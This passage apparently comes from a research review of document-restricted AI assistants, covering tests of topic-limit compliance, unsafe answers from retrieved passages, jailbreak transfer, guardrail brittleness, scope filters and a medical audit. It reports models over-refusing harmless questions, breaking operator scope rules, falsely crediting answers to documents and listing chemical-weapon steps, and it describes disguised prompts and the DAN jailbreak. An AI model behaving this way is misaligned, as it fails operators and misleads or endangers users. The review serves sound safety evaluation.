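| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
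| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

The bottom row fits the idea that off-topic questions meet no second barrier. An and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B, gave unsafe answers to only 0.3% of harmful questions without documents. Llama 3.1 8B refused only about a quarter of plain off-topic questions, although its instructions forbade answering them. The two tests measure different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

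The two top-scoring models did well on every measure. Lei and colleagues still regard a high score as necessary but not sufficient. They show that GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model answered a coding question outside their assigned role after a further change to the prompt.

Answering one off-topic question also made the models more likely to answer later ones. In a human resources role, Llama 3.3 70B refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53.0% after it had answered a disguised one in the same conversation. Gemma 3 27B kept refusing plain questions, but its refusals of disguised ones fell from 74.2% to 23.3%. An assistant that passes a test in which each question is asked separately may therefore do much worse in a long conversation.

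The rule's position in the prompt also seems to matter. When the group added a reminder of the operator's instructions after the user's text, Llama 3.3 70B refused 85.4% of disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and still accepted 98.3% of in-scope ones. But the same reminder reduced Gemma 3 27B's acceptance of in-scope questions from 73.7% to 37.1%.

McCauley and colleagues at the AI security company HiddenLayer report better results for 32 model configurations, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each test paired an operator's rule with one user message that asked the model, directly or indirectly, to break it. On average, models followed rules about topic or stance 93.8% of the time, more often than any other kind of operator's rule. They followed rules about which tools they could use only 71.0% of the time. Across all kinds of rule, average compliance with the operator's rule when users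 directly asked for a breach rose from 78.3% to 93.2% if the operator's text also told the model to ignore attempts to override it.

The disguises Lei and colleagues used probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Qwen3 235B refused 99.3% of their plain off-topic questions but only 28.7% of the disguised ones. It also scored 72.6% for topic and stance in the HiddenLayer tests, one of the weaker results, so an operator can't assume that a large model will reach the average.

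Some models may not prioritise the operator's instructions over the user's. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models with conflicting instructions on formatting, word choice and style. Some favoured the operator, some favoured the user, and for others the source of the instruction made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user. Topic limits may work differently, since a model can learn to stay within a subject without learning a general order of priority.

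### Harmful questions with and without documents

An and colleagues tested 11 models and found that most of them gave more harmful answers when limited to safe documents than without them.

The experiments used 5,592 harmful questions from nine existing datasets, sorted into 16 categories of risk. For each question, a keyword search retrieved five passages from about 20 million Wikipedia passages. Each model answered once from its own knowledge, once when told to use only the retrieved passages, and once when allowed to use both. Llama Guard 2, a model Meta trained to recognise unsafe text, classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

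Eight of the 11 models gave unsafe answers much more often when they were given passages. For Llama-3-8B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of categories in which it gave unsafe answers rose from 7 to all 16. The rates were nearly the same whether or not the model was allowed to use its own knowledge, so instructing it to stay within the documents gave almost no protection.

Harmful material in Wikipedia could explain only a small part of this. The group used two models and a manual check to look for passages that contained a harmful answer, and found at least one in only 5.3% of the sets. The table shows how often a selection of the models gave unsafe answers:

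| Model | No passages | All five passages safe | At least one unsafe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Weighting the last two columns by how often each kind of set occurred gives an overall rate with passages of about 12.8% for GPT-4o and 1.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models that were safest without passages were generally also the safest with them.

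For Llama-3-8B, 81.8% of the unsafe answers came with safe passages. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly 95% of all the sets of passages were safe. Comparing the first two columns of the table gives better evidence, since they cover almost the same questions. The last column is harder to interpret because unsafe passages turned up mostly for questions about malware, which was already one of Llama-3-8B's weakest categories without any passages. The questions themselves may therefore account for some of the difference.

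An and colleagues describe the safety of Gemma-7B, an apparent exception, as deceptive. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions even when given passages that contained the answers, while no other model refused more than 4.7%. Gemma often misclassified relevant passages as irrelevant, which also made it look cautious on harmful questions. A test with only harmful questions would not have revealed the problem.

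### How safe passages led to unsafe answers

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when given safe passages. In some, the model repurposed information from the passages. For example, it used a passage on why people deny climate change, and how to respond to them, to write a speech meant to mislead the public. In others, the model added harmful content from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents.

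In one published example, the request was for a guide to evading the police in a car chase. Llama-3-8B refused it when given no passages. The search returned a history of car chases, a general article on the subject, a discussion of police use of force, the biography of a fugitive bank robber and a passage about Spitfire pilots escaping German fighters. None of them answered the question. Given these passages, the model wrote the guide and introduced it as based on the provided documents, though nearly every point came from elsewhere. The only point it took from a passage concerned devices that police use to track cars, which it turned into advice for the driver.

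The false attribution matters for any restricted assistant. A reader would assume the guide summarized the documents, much as the grandfather in the worked example would assume a children's dose was the clinic's own advice.

An and colleagues suspect that the task causes the unsafe answers. Safety training mostly uses requests without sources, while a RAG prompt asks the model to summarise sources, and relevant sources may make the topic look acceptable. Once the model starts answering, it draws on whatever it knows to be helpful. They didn't test this explanation directly, but they found that a single passage was enough to change a model's behaviour noticeably and that more passages made unsafe answers more likely.

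Retrieved passages can apparently make an assistant less safe even when they argue against the behaviour the user asked about. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) describes this happening in assistants that search the web, with genuine, unaltered pages and no attacker.

### The random-document test

The experiment most similar to the clinic's problem used harmless questions. An and colleagues took 445 questions from Natural Questions and replaced the relevant passages with five random ones, but still instructed the models to use only the documents. A model that followed this instruction would get every question wrong, so any correct answer came from the model's own knowledge or from luck.

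| Model | Correct with relevant passages | Correct with random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Medium | 63.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 71.0% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 66.3% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 2.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.2% | 0.3% |

Models probably broke the rule more often than these figures show. The group counted only exact matches with the expected answer, so a model that ignored the documents and got the answer wrong looked the same as one that abstained.

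The results for Llama-3-8B show another problem with the test. The model almost never answered correctly when given random passages, yet it gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of harmful questions when given safe passages on a related topic. This fits the missing-answer experiments, in which related text led to more unsupported answers than random text. An operator who tests an assistant with random documents may therefore be too confident in it.

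### Jailbreaks that failed once documents were added

Retrieval made direct requests riskier, but it also hindered the jailbreaks that An and colleagues tried. They ran two automated methods on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B v0.3, each of which searches for text that will make a particular model comply. For each model, they picked 50 harmful questions that it refused both with and without documents, and made five attempts per question.

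The jailbreak methods worked well against Llama-3-8B when it had no documents. Most of the same jailbreaks failed when the prompt also contained retrieved passages, regardless of how many. The results for Mistral were similar, but the drop was smaller. The method that produces readable text carried over to prompts with passages slightly better than the one that produces gibberish.

The group then built jailbreaks with the passages already in the prompt. These worked while the passages stayed the same. But a live system uses the user's whole message as its search query, so adding the jailbreak changed which passages the search returned, and the success rate fell. It was still higher than for jailbreaks built without documents.

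This gives a clinic only limited protection. Both methods need full access to the model's internals, which a patient typing into a website doesn't have. They also produce text that works only under narrow conditions, so their failure doesn't show what would happen if someone rephrased a request in plain language, or if many people tried at once, as users of 4chan did with a vaccine chatbot. By design, the test also left out every question that a model with documents already answered without a jailbreak.

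### Replications on later models

An and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, using a retriever that matched only keywords. Their automated judge agreed with a second one on 85% of answers. They treated unlicensed legal and medical advice as harmful in every setting, though they acknowledge that answering a legal question may be acceptable when the documents are statutes. A law firm's assistant could therefore be counted as unsafe for doing its job properly.

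In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) partly repeated the experiment on five small open models. They removed the retriever and chose the documents themselves, which let them compare four conditions for each of 346 harmful questions: no documents, a document that contained the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. When they gave the model documents, they told it to use only those.

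Harmful answers were most common when a document contained a harmful answer, and least common with random documents. The effect of safe documents on the same topic varied by model. Compared with using no documents, the rate of harmful answers was about the same or lower for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3, slightly higher for Phi-4, and clearly higher only for Qwen2.5 7B. So safe but related documents don't make every model less safe, though the earlier study might suggest they do.

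The two studies used different kinds of requests, which may explain part of their disagreement. The examples that An and colleagues published in detail are requests for a guide and a speech, which a model can write from loosely related material. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded requests to write harmful content and asked questions with specific answers. The models, documents and judges also differed, so the type of request can't be the whole explanation.

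They measured separately how often a model gave the particular harmful answer they had in mind:

| Model | No documents | Same topic, no answer | Random documents | Document with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 8.7% | 2.0% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 18.8% | 0.9% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 12.7% | 3.2% | 41.0% |
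| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% | 82.9% |

The second and third columns matter most for a restricted assistant. In both, the documents lacked the answer, so nearly every correct answer broke the scope rule. All five models broke it more often with documents on the topic than with random ones, and Ministral 3 broke it about 20 times as often. The experiment used the same questions in both conditions, and its results support the earlier finding about related passages.

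In one case, Qwen2.5 7B correctly stated that the documents didn't contain the requested information about a chemical weapon, then listed steps anyway. With random documents, it made the same statement and stopped. Software that searches for a phrase such as "the documents do not contain" would have counted both replies as abstentions.

The study also distinguishes refusing because a request is dangerous from refusing because the documents lack the answer. Models gave the second reason more often when the documents were random. When Phi-4 was asked about a way of causing fatal car accidents and had no documents, it refused and suggested where to seek help. With random documents, it replied that the texts were about gardening and didn't cover the subject. Both replies are safe, but they could have very different effects on someone in distress. If a clinic's assistant answers a message about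 suicide with "our leaflets don't cover this", it follows its scope rule but may still fail the person who wrote the message.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out medical and legal advice because what counts as harmful there depends so much on context. They also didn't test commercial models, since sending them harmful questions would have broken the providers' terms of use.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including one commercial model, GPT-4o-mini. The systems could decide whether to search Wikipedia or the web, so they weren't restricted to a document set. All five models refused fewer harmful requests once they could search Wikipedia. On one of the two harmfulness benchmarks, the refusal rate fell from 96% to 68% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 96% to 85% for GPT-4o-mini.

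Safety instructions had mixed effects on this loss, although Yu and colleagues conclude that they fail to prevent it. On the same benchmark, the instructions brought Llama 3.2 3B back from 86% to 97%, close to its original 98%, and Qwen back to 84%, but GPT-4o-mini fell further, to 76%. On the two harmfulness benchmarks, all four open models with Wikipedia access refused more often than versions with their safety training removed, although the group writes that models with retrieval often behave less safely than such versions.

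### Harmless questions refused because of a passage

Retrieved passages can also lead a model to refuse harmless questions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, paired harmless questions with three, five or seven passages, some of which contained harmful instructions. One question asked for the clinical steps in evaluating chest pain, and one of its passages offered a fake medical certificate for euthanasia. The prompt told the models to answer using only the passages.

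Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama rarely refused when every passage was harmless, but it refused more often as the number of harmful passages grew. It refused most often on chemistry, followed by medicine and law. A model that An and colleagues would have praised for caution could therefore refuse too many of a pharmacist's harmless questions to be of much use.

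These rates don't carry over directly to a vetted document set, because Maskey and colleagues took the harmful text from datasets of dangerous answers, which no hospital would index on purpose. But legitimate medical text can look similar. An overdose leaflet has to name toxic amounts, and a safeguarding guide has to describe abuse. If a model treats such a passage as a warning sign, a worried parent who asks how much paracetamol is too much may get a refusal even though the answer is in the prompt.

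The group also tried to reduce refusals of harmless questions by shifting the model's internal activity towards its pattern when it answers normally. The refusal rate on these questions fell to 4.3% for Llama and to zero for Qwen. The true improvement may be smaller, because the group chose the settings using part of the test data. The main results also cover only harmless questions, so they don't show whether the adjusted models still refused harmful ones.

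## Tests of filters that reject out-of-scope questions

An operator who can't rely on the answering model to stay within its documents can add a scope filter, but the filter can let out-of-scope questions through or turn away questions that the documents answer.

### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a similarity threshold, which rejects a question when no passage scores high enough against it. It adds almost no computation because the retriever already computes the scores, but no single threshold worked in the heart clinic example.

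A trained classifier also works from the question's embedding, but it learns the boundary from questions people have labelled as in or out of scope. The operator has to supply examples of both, and nobody can list everything patients might ask.

The operator can also use a second language model as a judge, giving it the question and either a description of the scope or the passages. A capable model can detect that a question about a four-year-old is out of scope for leaflets about adults. The judge adds delay and cost, though, and users can try to jailbreak it too, because it reads their text.

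A fourth kind of filter withholds a finished answer if the passages don't support it. At the clinic, this could catch a children's dose that came from the model's own knowledge, since no leaflet gives one. It would still miss the adult dose in the earlier example.

### How the embedding filters work

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested trained classifiers and a language model used as a judge. For most of the classifiers, they first computed an embedding of 768 numbers for each text in the document set. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the embeddings vary most, called principal components, and kept the first 200. The first component captures the most variation, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying at right angles to the earlier ones.

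They kept only *m* of these components, choosing either those with the most variation or those that best separated in-scope questions from out-of-scope ones. To measure separation, they ran a statistical test on each component using labelled questions.

A new question then gets its own embedding, which the filter projects onto the chosen components:

$$e'_q = e_q\,PC_m^{T}$$

Here *e_q* is the question's embedding, and the rows of *PC_m* are the chosen components. The result, *e′_q*, has only *m* numbers, one for the question's position along each component.

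Three of the filters classify a question by its neighbours. Each draws a ball, a cube or a box around the question and gives it the majority label of the training questions inside, or rejects it if there are none. Three others fit a rule to all the training questions: logistic regression, a support vector machine and a Gaussian mixture model, which represents groups of questions as overlapping clouds of points. The researchers also retrained a language model to pull in-scope questions into tight clusters and push the others away.

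The documents affect only the choice of directions. Each filter then compares the new question with other questions, so its decision reflects what users typically ask rather than which facts the documents contain. If the clinic used such a filter, the filter could easily accept a question about a heart drug that no leaflet mentions.

### Clean questions and hostile ones

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues first mixed COVID-19 vaccine questions with an equal number on other subjects, such as chess, cooking and film. The two best filters sorted 98.5% of them correctly. The best result was 97.6% for questions about substance use and somewhat lower on two general collections. Reducing the embeddings to a few components saved computation but hardly changed accuracy. Across 16 subjects, the best filter with reduced embeddings averaged 95.4%, and a nearest-neighbour method with the full embeddings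 averaged 95.2%.

A restricted assistant rarely has to distinguish questions about vaccines from questions about chess. For a harder test, the group had GPT-4o write hostile or misleading messages. Filters trained on some of these messages scored up to 94.2% when tested on the rest, mixed with vaccine questions.

Near-duplicates probably account for part of that score. One filter classified 93.7% of the test questions correctly, even though it could accept a question only if a training question lay within a tiny cube around it with sides of 0.01. About 44% of the test questions had such a neighbour, and about half of all the test questions were about vaccines. Most of the vaccine questions in the test must therefore have been almost identical to training questions.

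The group also had messages that users of the forum 4chan sent in a real attack on VIRA, a public chatbot for questions about COVID-19 vaccines. *Benchmark Data and Evaluation Framework for Intent Discovery Around COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* (Gretz, Toledo and colleagues, 2022) describes how VIRA worked. A classifier matched each message to one of 181 known questions or concerns, and VIRA sent a reply that health experts had written in advance. If no match was confident enough, it sent a stock response. VIRA could therefore choose the wrong reply but, unlike a RAG assistant, could not write a new one.

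Gretz and colleagues released more than 8,000 conversations but left out those from 29 and 30 July 2021, when VIRA received many toxic messages, presumably from people trying to break it. These are probably the 4chan messages that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues say are missing from the public logs.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues labelled 201 of the 4chan messages by hand as in or out of scope and tested 13 versions of their filters on them. Two versions found no training questions near any of the messages, so they rejected every message under the rule for empty neighbourhoods. Both scored 76.6% because 154 of the 201 messages were out of scope.

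The best version scored 77.1%, getting one more message right than a filter that rejects everything. The other ten scored below 76.6%, and the one that used a retrained language model scored 62.2%. Some of those ten may still be more useful than rejecting everything, but overall accuracy doesn't measure that. These results don't support the paper's current title, *Simple Methods Defend RAG Systems Well Against Real-World Attacks*.

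Some results in the appendix look much better, with accuracy up to 99.6% on 4chan messages, but that test contained only out-of-scope messages, so a filter that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

### The end-to-end test

In a later test, the group ran the filters on the 300 questions from the answer-rating study described earlier, half in scope and half from 4chan, and reported wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted questions separately. GPT-4o had reworded the in-scope questions. For comparison, the group also used GPT-4o to judge the questions, giving it a list of questions the assistant should answer and a list of hostile messages.

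| Filter | In-scope questions accepted | Out-of-scope questions caught | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 126 of 150 | 89 of 150 | 71.7% |
| Gaussian mixture model | 134 of 150 | 48 of 150 | 60.7% |
| Neighbours in a ball | 73 of 150 | 98 of 150 | 57.0% |
| Neighbours in a box | 50 of 150 | 119 of 150 | 56.3% |
| Support vector machine | 107 of 150 | 57 of 150 | 54.7% |
| Neighbours in a cube | 64 of 150 | 98 of 150 | 54.0% |
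| Logistic regression | 71 of 150 | 87 of 150 | 52.7% |

Random guessing would get about 50% right. The neighbour filters rejected more than half of the in-scope questions, probably because rewording had removed the near-duplicates they depended on. Logistic regression had scored up to 90.3% on the vaccine questions and model-written attacks.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues describe the mixture model's performance as comparable to GPT-4o's but acknowledge that GPT-4o was more accurate. GPT-4o got 33 more questions right and caught nearly twice as many out-of-scope ones, so "comparable" overstates the mixture model's performance. Its result may also be slightly inflated, because the group picked it as the best of its six simple filters on these same 300 questions.

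The mixture model's clear advantage is speed. It took 26 microseconds per question, while GPT-4o took 3.2 seconds. The 26 microseconds probably don't include computing the question's embedding, but a RAG system usually computes that for retrieval anyway. An operator could hide some of GPT-4o's delay by running it while the answering model writes, then withholding the answer if GPT-4o rejects the question.

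Changing the judge's prompt mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. One alternative accepted 137 in-scope questions instead of 126 but caught only 73 out-of-scope ones instead of 89. The group's automatically optimised prompt did worse on both counts. A majority vote over five runs improved the total by only one question.

### What the labels mean

The group counted all 150 of the 4chan questions as out of scope because of where people had posted them. In the hand-labelled sample, though, 47 of 201 messages were in scope. If the same proportion held here, about 35 of the 150 questions were in scope, and a filter was right to accept them. The recorded rejection rates were 32% for the mixture model and 59% for GPT-4o. Under the most favourable assumption, that every question a filter rejected was out of scope, the mixture model caught 48 of about 115 out-of-scope questions, or 42%,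 and GPT-4o caught 77%.

The group's training labels treat malicious questions as a type of out-of-scope question, and its model-written attacks include "Do COVID vaccines install microchips?" and "Vaccines cause more deaths than COVID." VIRA was meant to answer people who were hesitant about vaccines, some of whom sincerely believe such claims. A filter trained on these labels could learn to reject their questions.

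Human ratings of the answers don't resolve this. Raters found the answers to the 4chan questions less relevant but about as correct. Answers to out-of-scope questions that the mixture model let through averaged 4.54 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.04 for those it caught. The group suggests that this makes the filter's mistakes less risky. But some of the questions it let through may actually have been in scope, and a relevant answer to a harmful question may still be unsafe.

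The group also told GPT-4o not to decline when writing answers. Its main prompt used DAN, a character from a well-known jailbreak who answers every request. Nineteen questions still went unanswered, so the group used a second prompt that told the model to guess if the passages lacked the information. That left three unanswered. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that the model's own safeguards are not enough and that an external filter is crucial. That may be true, but this test can't show how often a model with an ordinary documents-only instruction would have abstained.

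### What the errors cost when most questions are in scope

Half of the test questions were out of scope, but most people who use a clinic's assistant probably ask about the clinic's subject. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 questions are out of scope, an invented but plausible figure. There are then 500 out-of-scope questions and 9,500 in-scope ones. With the error rates from the end-to-end test, the mixture model lets through

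$$500 \times \tfrac{102}{150} = 340$$

out-of-scope questions and turns away

$$9{,}500 \times \tfrac{16}{150} \approx 1{,}013$$

good ones. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives:

| | No filter | Mixture model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope questions let through | 500 | 340 | 203 |
| In-scope questions turned away | 0 | 1,013 | 1,520 |
| Share of rejected questions that were out of scope | – | 14% | 16% |

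The mixture-model filter rejects about 6.3 questions that should have received an answer for each out-of-scope question it stops, and the GPT-4o filter rejects about 5.1. Using either filter makes sense only if answering an out-of-scope question is at least five or six times as harmful as rejecting a good one. This could be true for questions about children's drug doses but probably isn't for questions about parking at the clinic.

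The best way to handle rejected questions also depends on these numbers. If the assistant passes rejected questions to a nurse, a needless rejection takes up staff time, but the patient still gets an answer. Nurses would receive about 1,170 of every 10,000 questions with the mixture model and about 1,820 with GPT-4o. If the assistant declines to answer, each needless rejection leaves an in-scope question unanswered.

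The error rates may not carry over to a clinic. The out-of-scope questions came from an attack, while the grandfather's question about his granddaughter was polite and used ordinary medical vocabulary. His question could be harder for a filter to separate from the clinic's usual ones than a message from 4chan would be.

### Questions that resemble the documents

In *ELOQ*, Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2024) studied questions that a document seems likely to answer but doesn't. They took 2,000 news articles from 2024, most of them too recent for the tested models to have seen in training, and had a language model list the main claims in each. They then hid a third of the claims at a time and had the model guess them without seeing the article, over several rounds. The model then removed the guesses that the article supported and turned the rest into questions.

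For example, an article about the American football player Justin Jefferson's recovery from an injury led to a question about why the Minnesota Vikings had drafted him in 2020. The article names him and the team but doesn't discuss the draft. The collection has about 10,200 out-of-scope questions and 9,100 in-scope ones. People who checked a sample of 216 agreed with 94.9% of the labels.

These questions are difficult for a similarity threshold to reject. When the group searched all 2,000 articles with five retrievers, the top result was the article behind the question 46–56% of the time, and that article was among the top ten 75–85% of the time. It is on the right subject but lacks the answer. The most accurate retriever also ranked these articles highest, so a better retriever doesn't solve the problem. The results give rankings rather than scores, so they don't rule out a threshold that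 works.

The group measured how often several models recognised that the article couldn't answer the question:

| Model | Plain instruction | With two examples | Step by step, and told to say if there was no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 62.4% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.1% | 77.9% | 79.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.0% | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 81.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.0% | 82.0% | 92.0% |

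Peng and colleagues attribute the scores in the last column to step-by-step reasoning. But that prompt, unlike the plain one, also included an instruction to state explicitly when the document couldn't answer the question, which may account for much of the gain. The scores are far higher than the refusal rates that Miao and colleagues found in newer models on workplace questions. The two collections differ in many ways, and the news questions may be easier because the software selected them partly for mentioning people, places or organisations missing from the article. A model can notice such a name more easily than it can notice that a document gives no age limit.

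The group then built a filter from a language model's internal activity. They gave the model the article, the question and an instruction such as "Can this document answer the question?", then trained a small classifier on the numbers in the model's final layer. For all three models tested this way, the classifier was more accurate than the model's written answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier was about as accurate as the much larger Llama 3.1 70B answering directly.

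As in the earlier experiments with inapplicable passages, the models seem to contain useful information that their written answers don't reflect. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifier was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the prompt for the written verdict asked only whether the question mentioned people, places or other things missing from the document. A question can mention only things in the document and still have no answer there. The training and test questions also came from the same generator.

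A classifier that used separate embeddings of the article and the question did worst of all the methods compared. The embeddings came from the same model that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used for their main filters. Whether a question is in scope depends on whether the text contains a particular fact, and an embedding of the whole text may not preserve that fact. Reading the article and question together avoids this problem, but it takes more computation and requires access to the model's internal numbers, which commercial providers usually don't provide.

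### Filters that read the retrieved text

Retrieved passages can make a filter that reads them less reliable. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in safety guardrails, which are models that classify questions or answers as safe or unsafe. The study tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two open OpenAI models prompted to do the same job. Each guardrail judged 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages attached. Each also judged about 54,000 answers from eight models, with and without the passages.

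Adding the harmless passages changed the guardrails' verdicts on 10.9% of questions on average, even though harmless text doesn't make a dangerous question safe. Of those changes, 72% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, on 24% of questions. The guardrails also changed their verdicts on 8.4% of answers on average. People checked 150 of those changes and found that 64% were for the worse.

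A single passage was enough to cause many of the changes, and adding more passages caused few others. Relevant passages usually affected the guardrails more than random ones did, but the difference was modest and varied by model. Changing the retriever reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

The group repeated the test with 1,569 safe questions chosen because models often refuse them by mistake. The guardrails changed about 14% of their verdicts, but only a third of the changes were for the worse. Encyclopedia text seems to make guardrails more likely to return a verdict of "safe", which corrects some false alarms but also causes them to miss some real dangers.

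She and colleagues tried two remedies. Letting the larger OpenAI model reason for longer made it change its verdicts less often, by about 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for answers. Telling the guardrails to ignore the passages also reduced the number of changes in several cases, but with four of the five guardrails, a larger share of the changes on harmful questions were for the worse.

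For harmful questions, an operator can avoid much of the problem by running the guardrail on the question before the software attaches any passages. A scope filter may need the passages to decide whether they contain an answer, so this isn't always possible for scope filters. A scope filter's decision should also change when the passages change, so the 10.9% figure isn't an error rate for such filters. The figure is still a reason to test any filter with the same retrieved text it will receive in use.

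Checking a finished answer is sometimes easier. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether a reply made clear that the document lacked the answer. With examples in the prompt and a majority vote, it agreed with people on 98.2% of 113 replies, compared with 87.6% without either. They told it to count any attempt to answer as a failure, even if the reply also admitted the information was missing. That rule would catch replies like Qwen2.5's in the earlier chemical weapon example. But recognising an abstention is much simpler than checking every claim in an answer against the passages.

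### Filters in conversation

In all of these tests, the filters judged questions one at a time. Gretz and colleagues give an example in which a VIRA user asks about vaccination while breastfeeding and then writes, "what about if I'm pregnant?" The second message doesn't mention vaccines, so a filter that receives only that message can't reliably identify the subject. Similarly, a patient at the heart clinic could ask about painkillers and then write, "And for a four-year-old?"

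If a language model already rewrites follow-up questions for the search, the filter can judge the rewritten version. But if the rewrite drops a detail such as a child's age, the filter will judge a different question from the one the patient asked. Giving the filter the whole conversation keeps that detail, but several acceptable questions about heart failure might make a new, out-of-scope question look acceptable too. Lei and colleagues found that answering models became more willing to go off topic after doing so once, so an operator should also test whether a filter becomes less strict over a long conversation.

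The set of in-scope questions can also change. Gretz and colleagues had to keep adding to VIRA's list of questions as new virus variants appeared and official guidance changed. A filter trained on older questions might reject a new one that the updated documents answer, so the operator needs to retest the filter whenever the documents change.

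## Expert audits of document-restricted tools in medicine and law

In an expert audit, specialists put questions to a finished tool and grade its answers. The grades reflect the combined effect of the documents, retriever, model and any filters, so they come closer to what a clinic or law firm would experience than a test of one component. But specialist time is expensive, which keeps samples small, and a bad grade doesn't show which component failed.

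### SmartGuideline in the AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, piloted the AI Airlock from May 2024 to March 2025. In this scheme, manufacturers and the regulator work out together how to test AI devices that existing rules were not written for. Four products completed the pilot. One was AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions from National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) guidance and part of the British National Formulary (BNF), a standard reference on medicines. It cites its sources, and AutoMedica designed it to withhold an answer when the documents don't contain one.

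AutoMedica compared SmartGuideline with GPT-4o. Doctors received questions derived from NICE guidance or the BNF and answered them with one of the two tools, without knowing which. A hallucination counted as major if it could have affected a clinical decision. An omission meant that the tool gave no answer, or replied that it lacked the information when the information was there. The results for the early version come from MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, and those for the later version from MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025):

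| Version and tool | Answers | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: SmartGuideline | 333 | 0 major | 35 (10.5%) |
| Early: GPT-4o | 80 | 6 major (7.5%) | 0 |
| Later: SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Later: GPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The pilot report instead lists 413 SmartGuideline answers for the early test, with an omission rate of 8.5%. The 413 is probably the test's total, mistakenly reported as SmartGuideline's share, since 333 and 80 add up to 413.

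### How much a count of zero rules out

A tool with a low error rate can get through a few hundred questions without an error by luck. If the true rate of major hallucinations is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing none in 333 answers is (1 − *p*)³³³. Setting this equal to 5% gives the usual upper limit:

$$(1-p)^{333} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.9\%$$

The early test is therefore compatible with a major hallucination rate of up to about 0.9%, or 90 in 10,000 questions. The later test, with 436 answers, lowers that limit to about 0.7%. Combining the two tests would lower it further, but AutoMedica changed the tool between them.

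The early test included only 80 answers from GPT-4o, so its true rate of major hallucinations could be anywhere from roughly 3% to 16%. Even so, the unequal samples are unlikely to explain the difference between the two tools. If both had been equally prone to major hallucinations, the chance of all six falling among those 80 answers would have been about 1 in 22,000. The later test used equal samples and found a similar difference.

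The choice of questions is a bigger limitation. The questions came from the same guidance that SmartGuideline searches, so the documents should have contained answers to most of them. The limit of 0.9% can't be extended to questions outside the documents, because models often answered anyway in the experiments with missing answers.

The early version was accidentally tested on some out-of-scope questions, because it could search only the NICE guidelines and many of the questions were about prescribing or side effects. Its performance improved once AutoMedica added drug data from the BNF. Some of the 35 omissions may therefore have been proper abstentions, which would count in the tool's favour, but MHRA does not report how many.

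AutoMedica also built the tool, ran the comparison and supplied the results, and it is unclear from the published account whether the reviewers were independent of the company. Hiding the tool's identity from the doctors reduces the risk of bias, but SmartGuideline's citations and refusals may have revealed it. GPT-4o is also a weak baseline for measuring the effect of the restriction itself. Giving GPT-4o the same passages and an ordinary documents-only instruction would have separated the effect of AutoMedica's safeguards from the effect of having the right text.

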